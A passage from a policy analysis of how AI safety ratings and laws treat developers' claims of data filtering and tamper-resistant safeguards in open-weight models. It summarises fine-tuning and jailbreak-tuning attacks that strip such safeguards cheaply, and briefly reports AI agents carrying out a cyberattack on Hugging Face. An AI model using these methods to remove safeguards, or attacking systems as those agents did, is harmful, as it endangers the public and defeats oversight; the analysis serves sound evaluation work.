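Defenders can reply that no defence is unbreakable and that one is still worthwhile if it makes attacks harder. Qi and colleagues accept this in principle. They point out that one standard rating for safes certifies only that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer who knows this can decide whether the safe is secure enough.

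Breaking these defences takes very little computation or money. Qi and colleagues estimate that their attacks on TAR took between 4.4 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each. A high-end chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish one in 18 to 105 minutes. At $5 an hour, five runs of the most expensive attack would cost less than $50. The attacks on RepNoise would take less than four minutes each. These figures are rough and exclude the time a person spends setting up the attack.

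TAR slows attackers down. At one learning rate, Rosati and colleagues needed about 66 steps to undo it, compared with about 30 for RMU, an unlearning method with no special protection against fine-tuning. But doubling a cost of a few dollars deters almost nobody. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering slows attackers more, and it can also force them to find hazardous text. Attackers don't need hazardous text to undo TAR, because harmless biology text brings the knowledge back.

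Only one person has to break a defence, because they can then upload the altered model for everyone else to download for free. A defence that stops 99 out of 100 attackers may therefore achieve little if the hundredth shares the result.

The reply is stronger for people who weaken a safeguard by accident, since they aren't searching for settings that defeat it and may never share the model. After ordinary, harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model averaged 0.26 on the harmfulness scale used by Hossain and colleagues, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. CRL achieved this modest benefit without losing much general ability, but TAR lost far more. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the original Llama model solved 74.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 4.8% for the second TAR version.

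## How do existing ratings treat these claims?

The best-known safety rating has an indicator for safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Its evidence sheets show whether a developer has such a safeguard but include no attack results, and the entry for gpt-oss omitted OpenAI's data-filtering claim. Other raters grade written safety policies, openness or published research, and a filtering claim only partly fits each of these categories.

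### What the fine-tuning indicator measures

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index includes an indicator called "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", which covers whether companies maintain safeguards that prevent fine-tuning from removing a model's built-in safety measures. The institute says that a company's filters stay active when customers fine-tune a model on the company's own platform, but that if the company publishes the weights, users can potentially disable every protection "unless tamper-resistant controls are in place".

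This definition suits refusals better than filtering, because filtering adds no built-in measure for an attacker to remove. Someone who read it literally could therefore leave filtering out of the evidence, even though filtering can resist fine-tuning better than defences added after training.

The institute places the indicator in its Current Harms domain, which covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". For this indicator, an outcome would be the result of an attack, such as how often a model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning. The Summer 2026 entries give no such result for any company. They mostly describe which weights a company has released and whether it offers fine-tuning on a platform.

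The entries that do mention working safeguards rely on company documents. Anthropic's entry says that safety mitigations are in place when customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and cites a post by Amazon Web Services, which sells the fine-tuning service. The institute also gives closed models the benefit of the doubt. Their entries read "Frontier model weights protected", but the institute says elsewhere that it cannot assess how well companies secure their weights, so the phrase can only mean that the company has not published them.

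### How much the indicator counts

Reviewers read the evidence for a whole domain and give each company one letter grade for it. They don't grade the indicator separately, and the indicators have no fixed weights. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get an overall grade.

Current Harms has nine indicators, including watermarking, user privacy, military use and four sets of benchmarks. If every reviewer weighted them equally, raising a company from F to A on the fine-tuning indicator would add 0.44 points to its domain score but only 0.07 to its overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4. For comparison, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in Summer 2026 was 0.38.

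The indicator's real weight may be even smaller. The institute's summary of the panel's reasoning in this domain discusses benchmarks, deaths and other incidents, and military work, but not fine-tuning. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its frontier model, received a C−, while Elon Musk's xAI, which keeps its frontier model closed, received an F. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how any reviewer judged the indicator.

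Several of the benchmarks in the domain reward refusals. AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 tests from Stanford, scores a model by the share of requests it appropriately refuses. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 had the highest average, 0.94, although the fine-tuning entry for Z.ai lists no safeguard to stop someone from training those refusals away. Another test, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures whether models refuse hazardous virology questions. A model trained on filtered data that answered incorrectly would presumably fail this test, even though it gave no useful help.

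### The same phrase in three editions

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition listed open-weight releases from five companies and described them all as having "No tamper-resistant safeguards". The Winter 2025 edition used the same phrase for all seven companies with open-weight releases. The Summer 2026 edition used it for six of the eight companies with such releases.

| Edition | Releases with the phrase | Releases without it |
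|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | DeepSeek's models, Gemma 3, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 1, GLM-4 | None |
| Winter 2025 | gpt-oss, Gemma 3, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 1, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 | None |
| Summer 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 1, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5, Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Mistral Large 3 | gpt-oss, Gemma 4 |

The phrase could mean that someone attacked the model's safeguards and they failed, that the developer claimed no tamper resistance, or that the institute found no mention of it. The cited sources make the first reading unlikely. In the Summer 2026 edition, the link for DeepSeek V4 leads to the download page for R1, an earlier model, and the link for GLM-5 leads to GLM-4.6. The link for Mistral Large 3 is a Google search for the model's name. The DeepSeek and GLM links are the same as in the previous edition, so the institute's staff probably carried these entries forward and updated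 the model names.

The phrase may still be accurate. No entry in the three editions mentions a developer claiming tamper-resistant safeguards for an open-weight release, and the defences that researchers have retested did badly. But the phrase doesn't distinguish a developer that tried a defence and failed from one that never tried.

### What the gpt-oss entries show

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, too late for the July edition. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the Winter edition until 8 November and drew on model cards and research papers. OpenAI's account of its filtering had therefore been available for about three months by then, but the entry mentions only the release of the weights and the absence of tamper-resistant safeguards.

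The entry described gpt-oss's refusals correctly, since OpenAI's own researchers had trained them away almost completely. It didn't cover whether filtering had made hazardous knowledge harder to restore, which OpenAI hadn't tested either. The institute's staff may have missed the filtering claim or thought it irrelevant to the indicator, so the omission doesn't show that they examined the claim and rejected it. Reviewers may also have known about the claim from elsewhere.

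The Summer 2026 entry is harder to interpret. It drops the phrase and says that OpenAI has released gpt-oss and a related family of models that support custom safety policies. A custom policy doesn't stop anyone from retraining gpt-oss, though a hurried reviewer might take it for a safeguard. OpenAI also couldn't have added tamper resistance to copies that people had already downloaded.

Google's entry now covers a new model, Gemma 4. Google could have added a safeguard to it, but the entry doesn't mention one. The institute labels gpt-oss, Gemma, Grok 1 and the Qwen models "non-frontier" but keeps the phrase for Grok 1 and Qwen, so it probably didn't drop the phrase because it thought weaker models needed no comment. Most likely, staff rewrote the gpt-oss and Gemma entries and left the phrase out.

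OpenAI's grade in Current Harms rose from C− to C between the two editions, while Google DeepMind's stayed at C. Over the same period, the institute added two indicators to the domain, tested newer models and changed part of the panel, so nobody outside the panel could attribute OpenAI's improvement to a missing phrase.

### Does filtering earn credit elsewhere in the Index?

Risk Assessment is the most natural domain for a measured effect like Moonshot's, because it covers tests of dangerous capabilities. In the closest entry there, the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the hacking abilities of Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, during training. The Institute doesn't say whether Anthropic removed data or how large the effect was. In another entry, it notes that Meta excluded material from its training data, but Meta did this to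 keep its model from seeing the answers to a test of machine-learning skill.

Two other indicators in this domain would suit filtering claims well. One covers how hard a company tries to bring out a model's hidden abilities, including by fine-tuning it. The other covers whether independent experts have checked the company's safety tests, and how much access they had to data and logs. But the domain assesses flagship models, which for OpenAI meant GPT-5.5. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible was the kind of serious effort the institute looks for, but the domain doesn't assess that model. For independent review, all nine companies are listed as "Not Mentioned".

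The Safety Frameworks domain covers the documents that set out how companies will handle severe risks. The mitigations the institute lists from these documents include refusal training, input and output filters, and access limits, but not data filtering.

The institute's advice to companies gives them little reason to filter data. In Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, it urged DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba to publish safety frameworks and whistleblower policies, but it did not mention data filtering or resistance to fine-tuning in its main recommendations to them. In Winter 2025, it advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights at all.

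Moonshot, which has published the most informative filtering claim so far, isn't among the nine companies. The institute chose the companies partly from a leaderboard of model performance in April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, four months before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Under the current indicator, "No tamper-resistant safeguards" would have been a fair entry for that model, and the institute would have had to record the comparison with and without security data elsewhere.

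### Believing reports while doubting commitments

The institute "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. One key finding of the same edition is that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

These statements concern different things, so they don't contradict each other. For its finding about commitments, the institute compared reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It didn't compare technical reports with what companies had done, so the finding is not evidence that model cards contain false statements. The panel also criticised four companies for weakening promises to pause development, but those promises were about future conduct, whereas a filtering claim describes work that the company says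 it has already done.

Still, a rater that doubts companies' commitments has some reason to be careful with their unverified reports. Assuming that reports are truthful also doesn't help with vague claims. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, so a developer that filters its data without mentioning it will look the same as one that doesn't filter.

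The institute wants stronger evidence than it can collect. In its conclusion, the panel maintains that the credibility of AI safety "requires external verification".

### SaferAI, the transparency index and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, ranks companies' published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, but its panel assigns the grades. Under these indicators, a policy of filtering data would count as risk treatment, which includes preventing misuse and providing affirmative evidence of safety. A sentence about filtering in one model's card would not be part of a framework, so it would probably count for little.

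Companies also score higher on the indicators for making measurable commitments. A company should pair each sign of danger with a test of whether its protections work, so that a model that crosses the danger threshold must meet a stated standard of protection. For filtering, a company might promise that if an unfiltered model scores above a certain level on hazardous biology, the released model will score below another level after a specified amount of fine-tuning. This would be much more useful to a rater than "we filter hazardous data", because someone could later check whether the company kept its promise.

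According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta's framework says that mitigations should withstand realistic attacks, which for open-weight releases include "modifying model behavior through continued training". Meta commits to this standard but doesn't report that any model has met it.

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, which all release open-weight models, have published no framework to grade. The panel still raised their scores slightly for signing general safety commitments, although these were only statements and one reviewer dismissed them as "generic and used only as a reference".

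The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures how much developers disclose about their models. A developer could score higher by fully describing a filter that had no effect than by keeping an effective one secret. Scoring disclosure would at least encourage developers to publish the methods and quantities that OpenAI and Moonshot left out.

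AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research and has extended it to May 2026. The list includes papers on dangerous capabilities and unlearning but excludes model cards, so a published experiment on filtering would probably count, but a filtering claim in a model card wouldn't. By Summer 2026, the list had 46 entries for Anthropic, 28 for OpenAI and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

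### Which scoring rule does each rater follow?

The AI Safety Index has elements of all three rules. Its description of Current Harms refers to robustness against adversarial attacks, which suggests the attack-result rule. In practice, its fine-tuning indicator is closer to the stated-practice rule, because the institute accepts company documents and runs no attacks. Reviewers may discount a weak claim, as they would under the evidence-scaled rule, but the institute publishes no scale for doing so. Two reviewers could therefore give the same filtering claim very different amounts of credit, and the developer wouldn't know what evidence would have earned more credit.

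SaferAI's indicators are based on the stated-practice rule, since they apply to what companies write in their frameworks, but they come closer to the evidence-scaled rule by favouring measurable thresholds and affirmative evidence of safety. The transparency index is also closest to the stated-practice rule, although its scores depend more on how detailed a statement is than on the practice itself.

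AI Lab Watch's research list gives credit for publishing evidence, whatever the result, so it doesn't fit any of the rules neatly. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which found no sizable effect from halving the biology data, would count as much as a study showing that the safeguard worked. The list is therefore a poor measure of a model's safety, but it doesn't penalise developers for publishing disappointing results.

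## Should a rater credit a practice because the developer states it?

A rater that follows the stated-practice rule gives full credit for the sentence "we filtered harmful data". That sentence is weak evidence because a developer that removed a few hundred documents can write it as truthfully as one that removed a tenth of its dataset. Laws against false safety statements don't solve the problem, since both developers are telling the truth.

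### The case for taking developers at their word

Under a rule that credits stated practices, a rater only has to read the model card and record whether the developer claims the practice, which takes minutes and no computing. Every company faces the same requirement and knows in advance what will earn credit. The rule also gives secretive developers a reason to disclose something, and even a short statement gives researchers and journalists something to ask about.

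Crediting stated practices helps small developers most. O'Brien and colleagues needed less than 1% of their training compute to filter their data, but testing a pretraining filter by comparing models trained with and without it can mean training a second model from scratch. If a rater required test results, a start-up that filtered carefully but couldn't afford the test would score the same as one that didn't filter at all.

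A developer can also choose to filter its data but can't guarantee that the filter will work. Chen and colleagues had little reason to expect that adding their most accurate classifier would produce their worst filter. Crediting the practice rewards a sensible attempt, but people read a safety rating to learn how dangerous a model is, and a failed attempt doesn't make the model less dangerous.

Developers' behaviour so far gives only weak support for crediting a practice because the developer states it. OpenAI and Moonshot both published unflattering results about their own filtering, which companies willing to write anything for credit would have left out. But neither company stood to gain much from a rating. The AI Safety Index left OpenAI's filtering claim out of its fine-tuning entry and doesn't cover Moonshot. Their candour is therefore poor evidence of what developers would write if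 raters gave credit for it.

Supporters can still argue that making a false public statement is risky for a developer because others can hold the developer to it, though how risky depends on the law.

### Who is liable for a false safety statement?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their most powerful models or how they manage those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith (California *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). New York's RAISE Act contains the same ban, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

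The definitions exclude many open-weight releases. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per training token. By that estimate, the models in *Deep Ignorance* each took about 2 × 10²², less than 1/4,000 of the threshold. A large company can also release a small model below the threshold, and a false claim about that model may not be covered.

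Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban but not to the fines. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits fines to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue. The New York State Legislature's amending bill, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same revenue threshold and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Only the state's attorney general can seek these fines, so a rater that catches a false claim can report it but can't sue.

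Neither law exempts Chinese companies. New York's applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. Publishing weights that New Yorkers can download seems to count as deployment. California's law has no provision specific to foreign developers.

It is less clear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as a frontier model. If it used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, training would pass the threshold after about six trillion tokens. But many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, and if this one used 50 billion, training would have to run for about 330 trillion tokens to pass the threshold. Even if Moonshot is covered and earns enough to be fined, an American state could have trouble collecting the fine from a company based in China.

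The subject of the claim matters too. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A false claim about filtering biology data could fit this definition. Moonshot's claim about hacking data fits less well, because a person who uses the model to write an exploit and then launches the attack is overseeing it. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and a developer might argue that most of what its filter removed was already public in this way.

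### Does consumer-protection law fill the gaps?

General consumer law has no computing threshold. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices by companies of any size, and it can reach foreign companies whose conduct causes foreseeable injury in the United States. The FTC asks whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It considers a claim's implied and literal meanings, and expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

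The last requirement could be useful against effect claims. A developer that advertised a model as unable to help with biological weapons, without having tested it, could violate the requirement even if nobody proved the claim false. A developer that says only "We filtered harmful data" takes less risk because it promises no result. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

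States have similar laws. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws on its title page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

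The case suggests that prosecutors will hold companies accountable for their safety assurances, but also that they need a lot of evidence before they can act. The suit followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which then told OpenAI about it. A missing data filter produces no such event. If someone misused an open-weight model, investigators would struggle to trace the harm to documents left in its training data. The attorney general also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and a rater can't issue subpoenas.

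### Could anyone show that "we filtered harmful data" is false?

They could if a witness or internal record proved that the developer had removed nothing. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who assembles training data may not qualify.

A developer's claim that it filtered its data is literally true if it ran any filter at all. A prosecutor could still argue that the claim is misleading because readers would expect a filter that worked. The developer would reply that it never promised a particular result and believed in good faith that the filter helped.

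Unclear wording can protect a company, as a dispute over another OpenAI model shows. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published safety framework required. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It judged that the model couldn't, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test. Critics thought the framework was clear. A claim like "we filtered harmful data" leaves even more room for dispute because, unlike the framework, it states no risk levels or required responses.

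A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, worried that the ban would push companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. But if raters give credit for statements, a developer that says nothing loses that credit. A developer that wants the credit without the legal risk therefore has an incentive to make its statements as vague as it can while keeping them true.

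### When does a statement carry information?

Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyse sellers who can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can verify what they disclose.

Suppose the quality of developers' filters is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If no developer discloses its filter's quality, a rater's best guess for each is 50, so every developer above 50 gains by disclosing. Those still silent then average 25, which gives those above 25 a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst developer has nothing to gain. The rater can therefore treat silence as a sign of a poor filter.

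The argument holds only if the rater can verify what developers disclose, and outsiders can rarely verify a filtering claim. It also depends on every developer knowing how well its filter works. A developer that never measured this has no result to disclose, so its silence may not mean that it found a bad one.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel considered the opposite case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, talk costs nothing and the listener can't check it. The speaker's words then carry information only to the extent that the two sides want similar things. In their standard example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the speaker wants a score that is $b$ higher than the truth, and both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. The greatest number of quality levels that the listener can tell apart is the largest whole number $N$ for which

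$$2N(N-1)\,b<1$$

If the developer wants a score 0.05 higher than the true one, the rater can distinguish at most three levels. At 0.1 the rater can distinguish at most two, and from 0.25 upwards the rater learns nothing. A developer that wants the highest score regardless of the truth is a worse case than any of these.

Some developers fear what their models could do, some employees would refuse to sign a false statement, and a lie could leak. These pressures discourage outright lies, but they do little to stop a developer from applying a trivial filter and claiming credit for it.

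### Two developers, one sentence

Suppose developer A removes hazardous biology from its data at every stage of training, which costs money and also removes some useful text. Developer B removes nothing. A rater announces that it will give full credit to any developer that says it filtered its data.

Developer A makes the statement. Developer B could lie, but it is safer for B to delete the few hundred documents that name any of a handful of pathogens and then make the same statement truthfully. Both get full credit, so the money A spent on its filter gives it no advantage over B.

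The damage to the score depends on how many developers behave like B. If a share $p$ of developers filter thoroughly and all of them say so, and a share $f$ of the rest make the same statement, then the probability that a developer making the statement filtered thoroughly is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose half of all developers filter thoroughly, and all of them say so. If none of the others makes the statement, the probability that a developer making it filters thoroughly is 100%. If a fifth of the others make it, the probability is 83%. If all of them do, it is 50%, which is what the rater believed before reading anything. Rewarding a fairly informative statement can therefore make it worthless, because the reward leads developers like B to make it too.

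The rule would also give full credit where the evidence is already discouraging. OpenAI would earn it for gpt-oss, despite finding no sizable effect from halving the biology data. TAR and RepNoise would also earn it for tamper-resistant training, although Qi and colleagues broke both defences.

### Details that make a statement testable

A statement becomes more informative when it gives details that B could not truthfully copy.

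| Detail | What it adds | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Stages filtered | Shows whether hazardous text could have returned after pretraining | An employee or auditor finds an unfiltered stage |
| Filter method | Lets outsiders rebuild the filter and try it on public text | Rerunning the filter gives different results |
| Share of data removed | Separates a trivial filter from a substantial one | The developer's own records show another figure |
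| Score of the released model | Shows what the model can do now | Anyone who repeats the test gets another score |
| Matched-pair result | Shows how much the filtering lowered the ability | An evaluator with both models finds a different gap |
| Named responsible person | Gives investigators someone to question | Nothing, unless that person denies responsibility |

A developer that reports the share of documents it removed also needs to state what the filter targeted and how many documents it started with. "We removed 5% of documents" could describe a careful biology filter or a routine clean-up of spam. A larger share isn't always better, because an aggressive filter also removes harmless science. A description of the filtering method helps readers interpret the share. For example, O'Brien and colleagues described their blocklist rule, so an outsider can test how many harmless papers it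 would catch.

A matched-pair result is the most informative item, as long as the developer also states how many tasks the test had.

Naming the person responsible for a statement puts their reputation at risk if it is false, though it doesn't make a vague statement more precise. American law has applied the same idea to company accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify them personally. A developer worried about harassment could give the name to the rater privately.

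A dishonest developer can invent details too, but anyone can check the released model's score within hours, and any employee who saw the real count of removed documents could expose a false one. Inventing a number also weakens the developer's legal defence, because it can't plausibly claim good faith for a number it knew to be wrong, whereas it could sincerely believe that a poor filter was helpful.

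Asking for details also makes a developer's silence more informative. Any developer that ran a filter can count what it removed, so a missing count is a bad sign. A missing matched pair is a weaker sign, because many honest developers never trained one.

### Would the details help attackers or competitors?

Some details about data filtering might help attackers if published. A blocklist shows which terms matter in a dangerous field, and a list of removed documents would be worse, because it would point an attacker to the text needed to restore the knowledge. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep both lists private, or to show them only to an auditor. That reason doesn't apply to the stages filtered, the total share removed or the test scores, because an attacker who has the weights can already measure what the model doesn't know.

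Competitors could learn from a detailed breakdown, such as how many documents a developer took from each source, and copyright holders could use it in court. An overall percentage for hazardous biology reveals much less.

Even a modest burden of disclosure weakens the argument that silence is a sign of low quality. In the example with quality spread from 0 to 100, suppose that disclosing is as bad for a developer as losing ten points. Developers below 20 then stay silent, and their average quality is 10. A developer at exactly 20 has no reason to disclose, because the burden offsets the ten points it would gain. A rater can't tell the worst developers in the silent group from the merely poor ones. The group stays small if raters ask only for details that developers can reveal with little burden.

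SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the documents they must publish, but they must keep the full version for five years and, where possible, describe what kind of information they removed and why. A rater could accept redacted filtering reports on the same terms and ask the developer to publish a hash of the unredacted report. An auditor who later gained access to the full report could use the hash to check whether the developer had changed it since making the claim.

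## Should credit wait for independent attack results?

Under the attack-result rule, a rater ignores the developer's claim until independent testers have attacked the safeguard and reported the results. This would stop nearly all empty claims from earning credit. However, outsiders seldom run the attacks that would show whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning. They test open-weight models often, but they mostly measure how well a model hacks or how readily it refuses.

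### The case for waiting

"Our safeguards resist tampering" is a prediction about what happens when somebody tampers with the model, so the obvious check is to try it. Outsiders need only download an open-weight model to do this, whereas they would need the developer's permission to test a closed one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, counts this among the benefits of openness. Outsiders can use the same public tools as an attacker to look for discrepancies between what a developer claims and how its model behaves.

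An attack can also distinguish a thorough data filter from a trivial one when two developers make the same claim, because their models should respond differently to fine-tuning on hazardous text. Neither developer has to reveal its data, and the test works equally well wherever the developer is based.

The best support for the rule comes from past tests of tamper-resistant training. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that research on these defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. But the best defences lasted several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. A rater that believed the people who built the defences would have overestimated the number of steps needed to break them, often by a factor of ten or more.

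A rater using this rule doesn't need to know how the safeguard came about. If no affordable amount of fine-tuning gives a model dangerous biological knowledge, the public is equally safe whether the developer filtered its data or never collected much biology. A small, weak model could therefore pass without any safeguard. That is acceptable if the rater is grading danger, but a rater that wants to reward filtering in particular would also need to compare a matched pair of models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

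### What an attack result has to contain

The claim "Independent testers attacked the model and the safeguard held" is about as vague as "we filtered harmful data", so a rater should ask for six things before giving credit.

A scorer should know who ran the test and who paid for it. Funding matters more when a safeguard passes than when it breaks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and gains if a cheaper rival looks unsafe. But GLM-5.3 is public, so anyone who doubts the result can try to reproduce it. A pass is harder to check because it depends on how hard the testers tried, and a contractor who hopes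 the developer will hire it again has a reason to stop early.

The rater should also set a minimum attack budget. Otherwise, a developer could claim resistance to just 50 steps of fine-tuning, pass an honest test of that claim, and receive the credit.

The testers should have tried several kinds of attack and tuned each one. Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks on 21 models. On 14 of the models, the highest harmfulness score came from a form of *jailbreak-tuning*, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests combined with wording designed to get past its refusals. On the other seven, a tester who ran only that attack would have missed the worst result. The average scores were close, at 0.84 for jailbreak-tuning and 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, so trying several attacks matters less for an undefended model than for one whose developer prepared for a particular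 attack.

A fifth requirement is a check that the model still works after the attack. This check can be small. Hossain and colleagues used 560 general-knowledge questions. When a model's score on these fell by at least 10%, its scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test.

Finally, the testers must measure the dangerous ability itself, because a filtered model that has stopped refusing may still give useless answers. Hossain and colleagues' published scores cover only refusals, though their software can also test models that lack the knowledge.

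An acceptable result might read like this, with invented numbers: "A university team, paid by the rater, fine-tuned the released weights on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. It tried five attacks with 40 settings each and repeated the best ones five times. The most successful run that preserved general ability raised the hazardous-biology score from 26% to 31%. The same attack raised a comparable unfiltered model's score to 52%."

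### Most outside tests measure something else

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI evaluated Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot launched it as a hosted service and four days before the planned release of its weights. They tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

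The institutes also gave K3 ten attempts at the simulated corporate network, which has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It succeeded completely once, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for its true success rate.

This is a good test of what K3 could do when it was released, but the institutes report no fine-tuning, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so an attacker would have had little refusal to remove. That result is not evidence of how durable a stronger safeguard would be.

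K3's weak exploit score also wouldn't have been good evidence of filtering, even if Moonshot had wanted to use it that way. The Decoder, a news site, suggested that the score might instead be explained by distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. A model trained this way might copy the stronger model's general skill but not its rarest abilities.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that ranks safety frameworks, tested GLM-5.2 in August 2026 through the public interface, without help from Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test.

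In an interface test, a refusal could come from the model or from a filter on the company's server. GLM-5.2 refused none of the requests, so SaferAI showed that the model, as Z.ai served it, had no working safeguard against them. The test couldn't show how the model would respond to fine-tuning. The model's strong biology score also couldn't show whether Z.ai had removed anything from the training data, because there was no unfiltered version for comparison. Claude's refusals made it harder to test, because a tester has to get rid of refusals before measuring what a model knows, and that may be impossible through a public interface.

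CAISI makes this distinction in its report on GLM-5.2. It explains that its safeguard tests measure resistance to *prompt-based jailbreaks*, meaning wording that tricks a model into complying, and that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well the model does on those tests. A rater that recorded the jailbreak score as "tamper resistance" would be ignoring CAISI's warning.

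A rater can easily give too much credit when a developer reports filtering and outside testing together. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an American open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company says it filtered the pretraining data "for harmful content" and commissioned tests from two security companies, Gray Swan and Irregular. But the filtering it describes targeted duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and the company leaves filters for individual harms to future models. The headings for the outside tests cover adversarial robustness, prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads), reward hacking (cheating on tasks) and hacking ability, and don't mention fine-tuning. A rater therefore couldn't credit Beam with keeping out weapons knowledge.

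Outside testers also got past Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals in November 2026, which does not test Moonshot's removal of hacking data.

| Test | Did the testers retrain the model? | Dangerous ability measured | Safeguard measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | None reported | Hacking | Refusals, in passing |
| SaferAI on GLM-5.2 | No | Hacking and biology | Refusals |
| CAISI's safeguard tests on GLM-5.2 | No, prompts only | Hacking, in separate tests | Refusals under jailbreaks |
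| Hossain and colleagues on 21 models | Yes | None | Refusals after tampering |
| Qi and colleagues on TAR | Yes | Knowledge related to biological weapons | Suppression of that knowledge |

Only the retest of TAR provides most of what a rater needs, and TAR is a research defence on a small model that few people use.

### Who would pay for the attacks?

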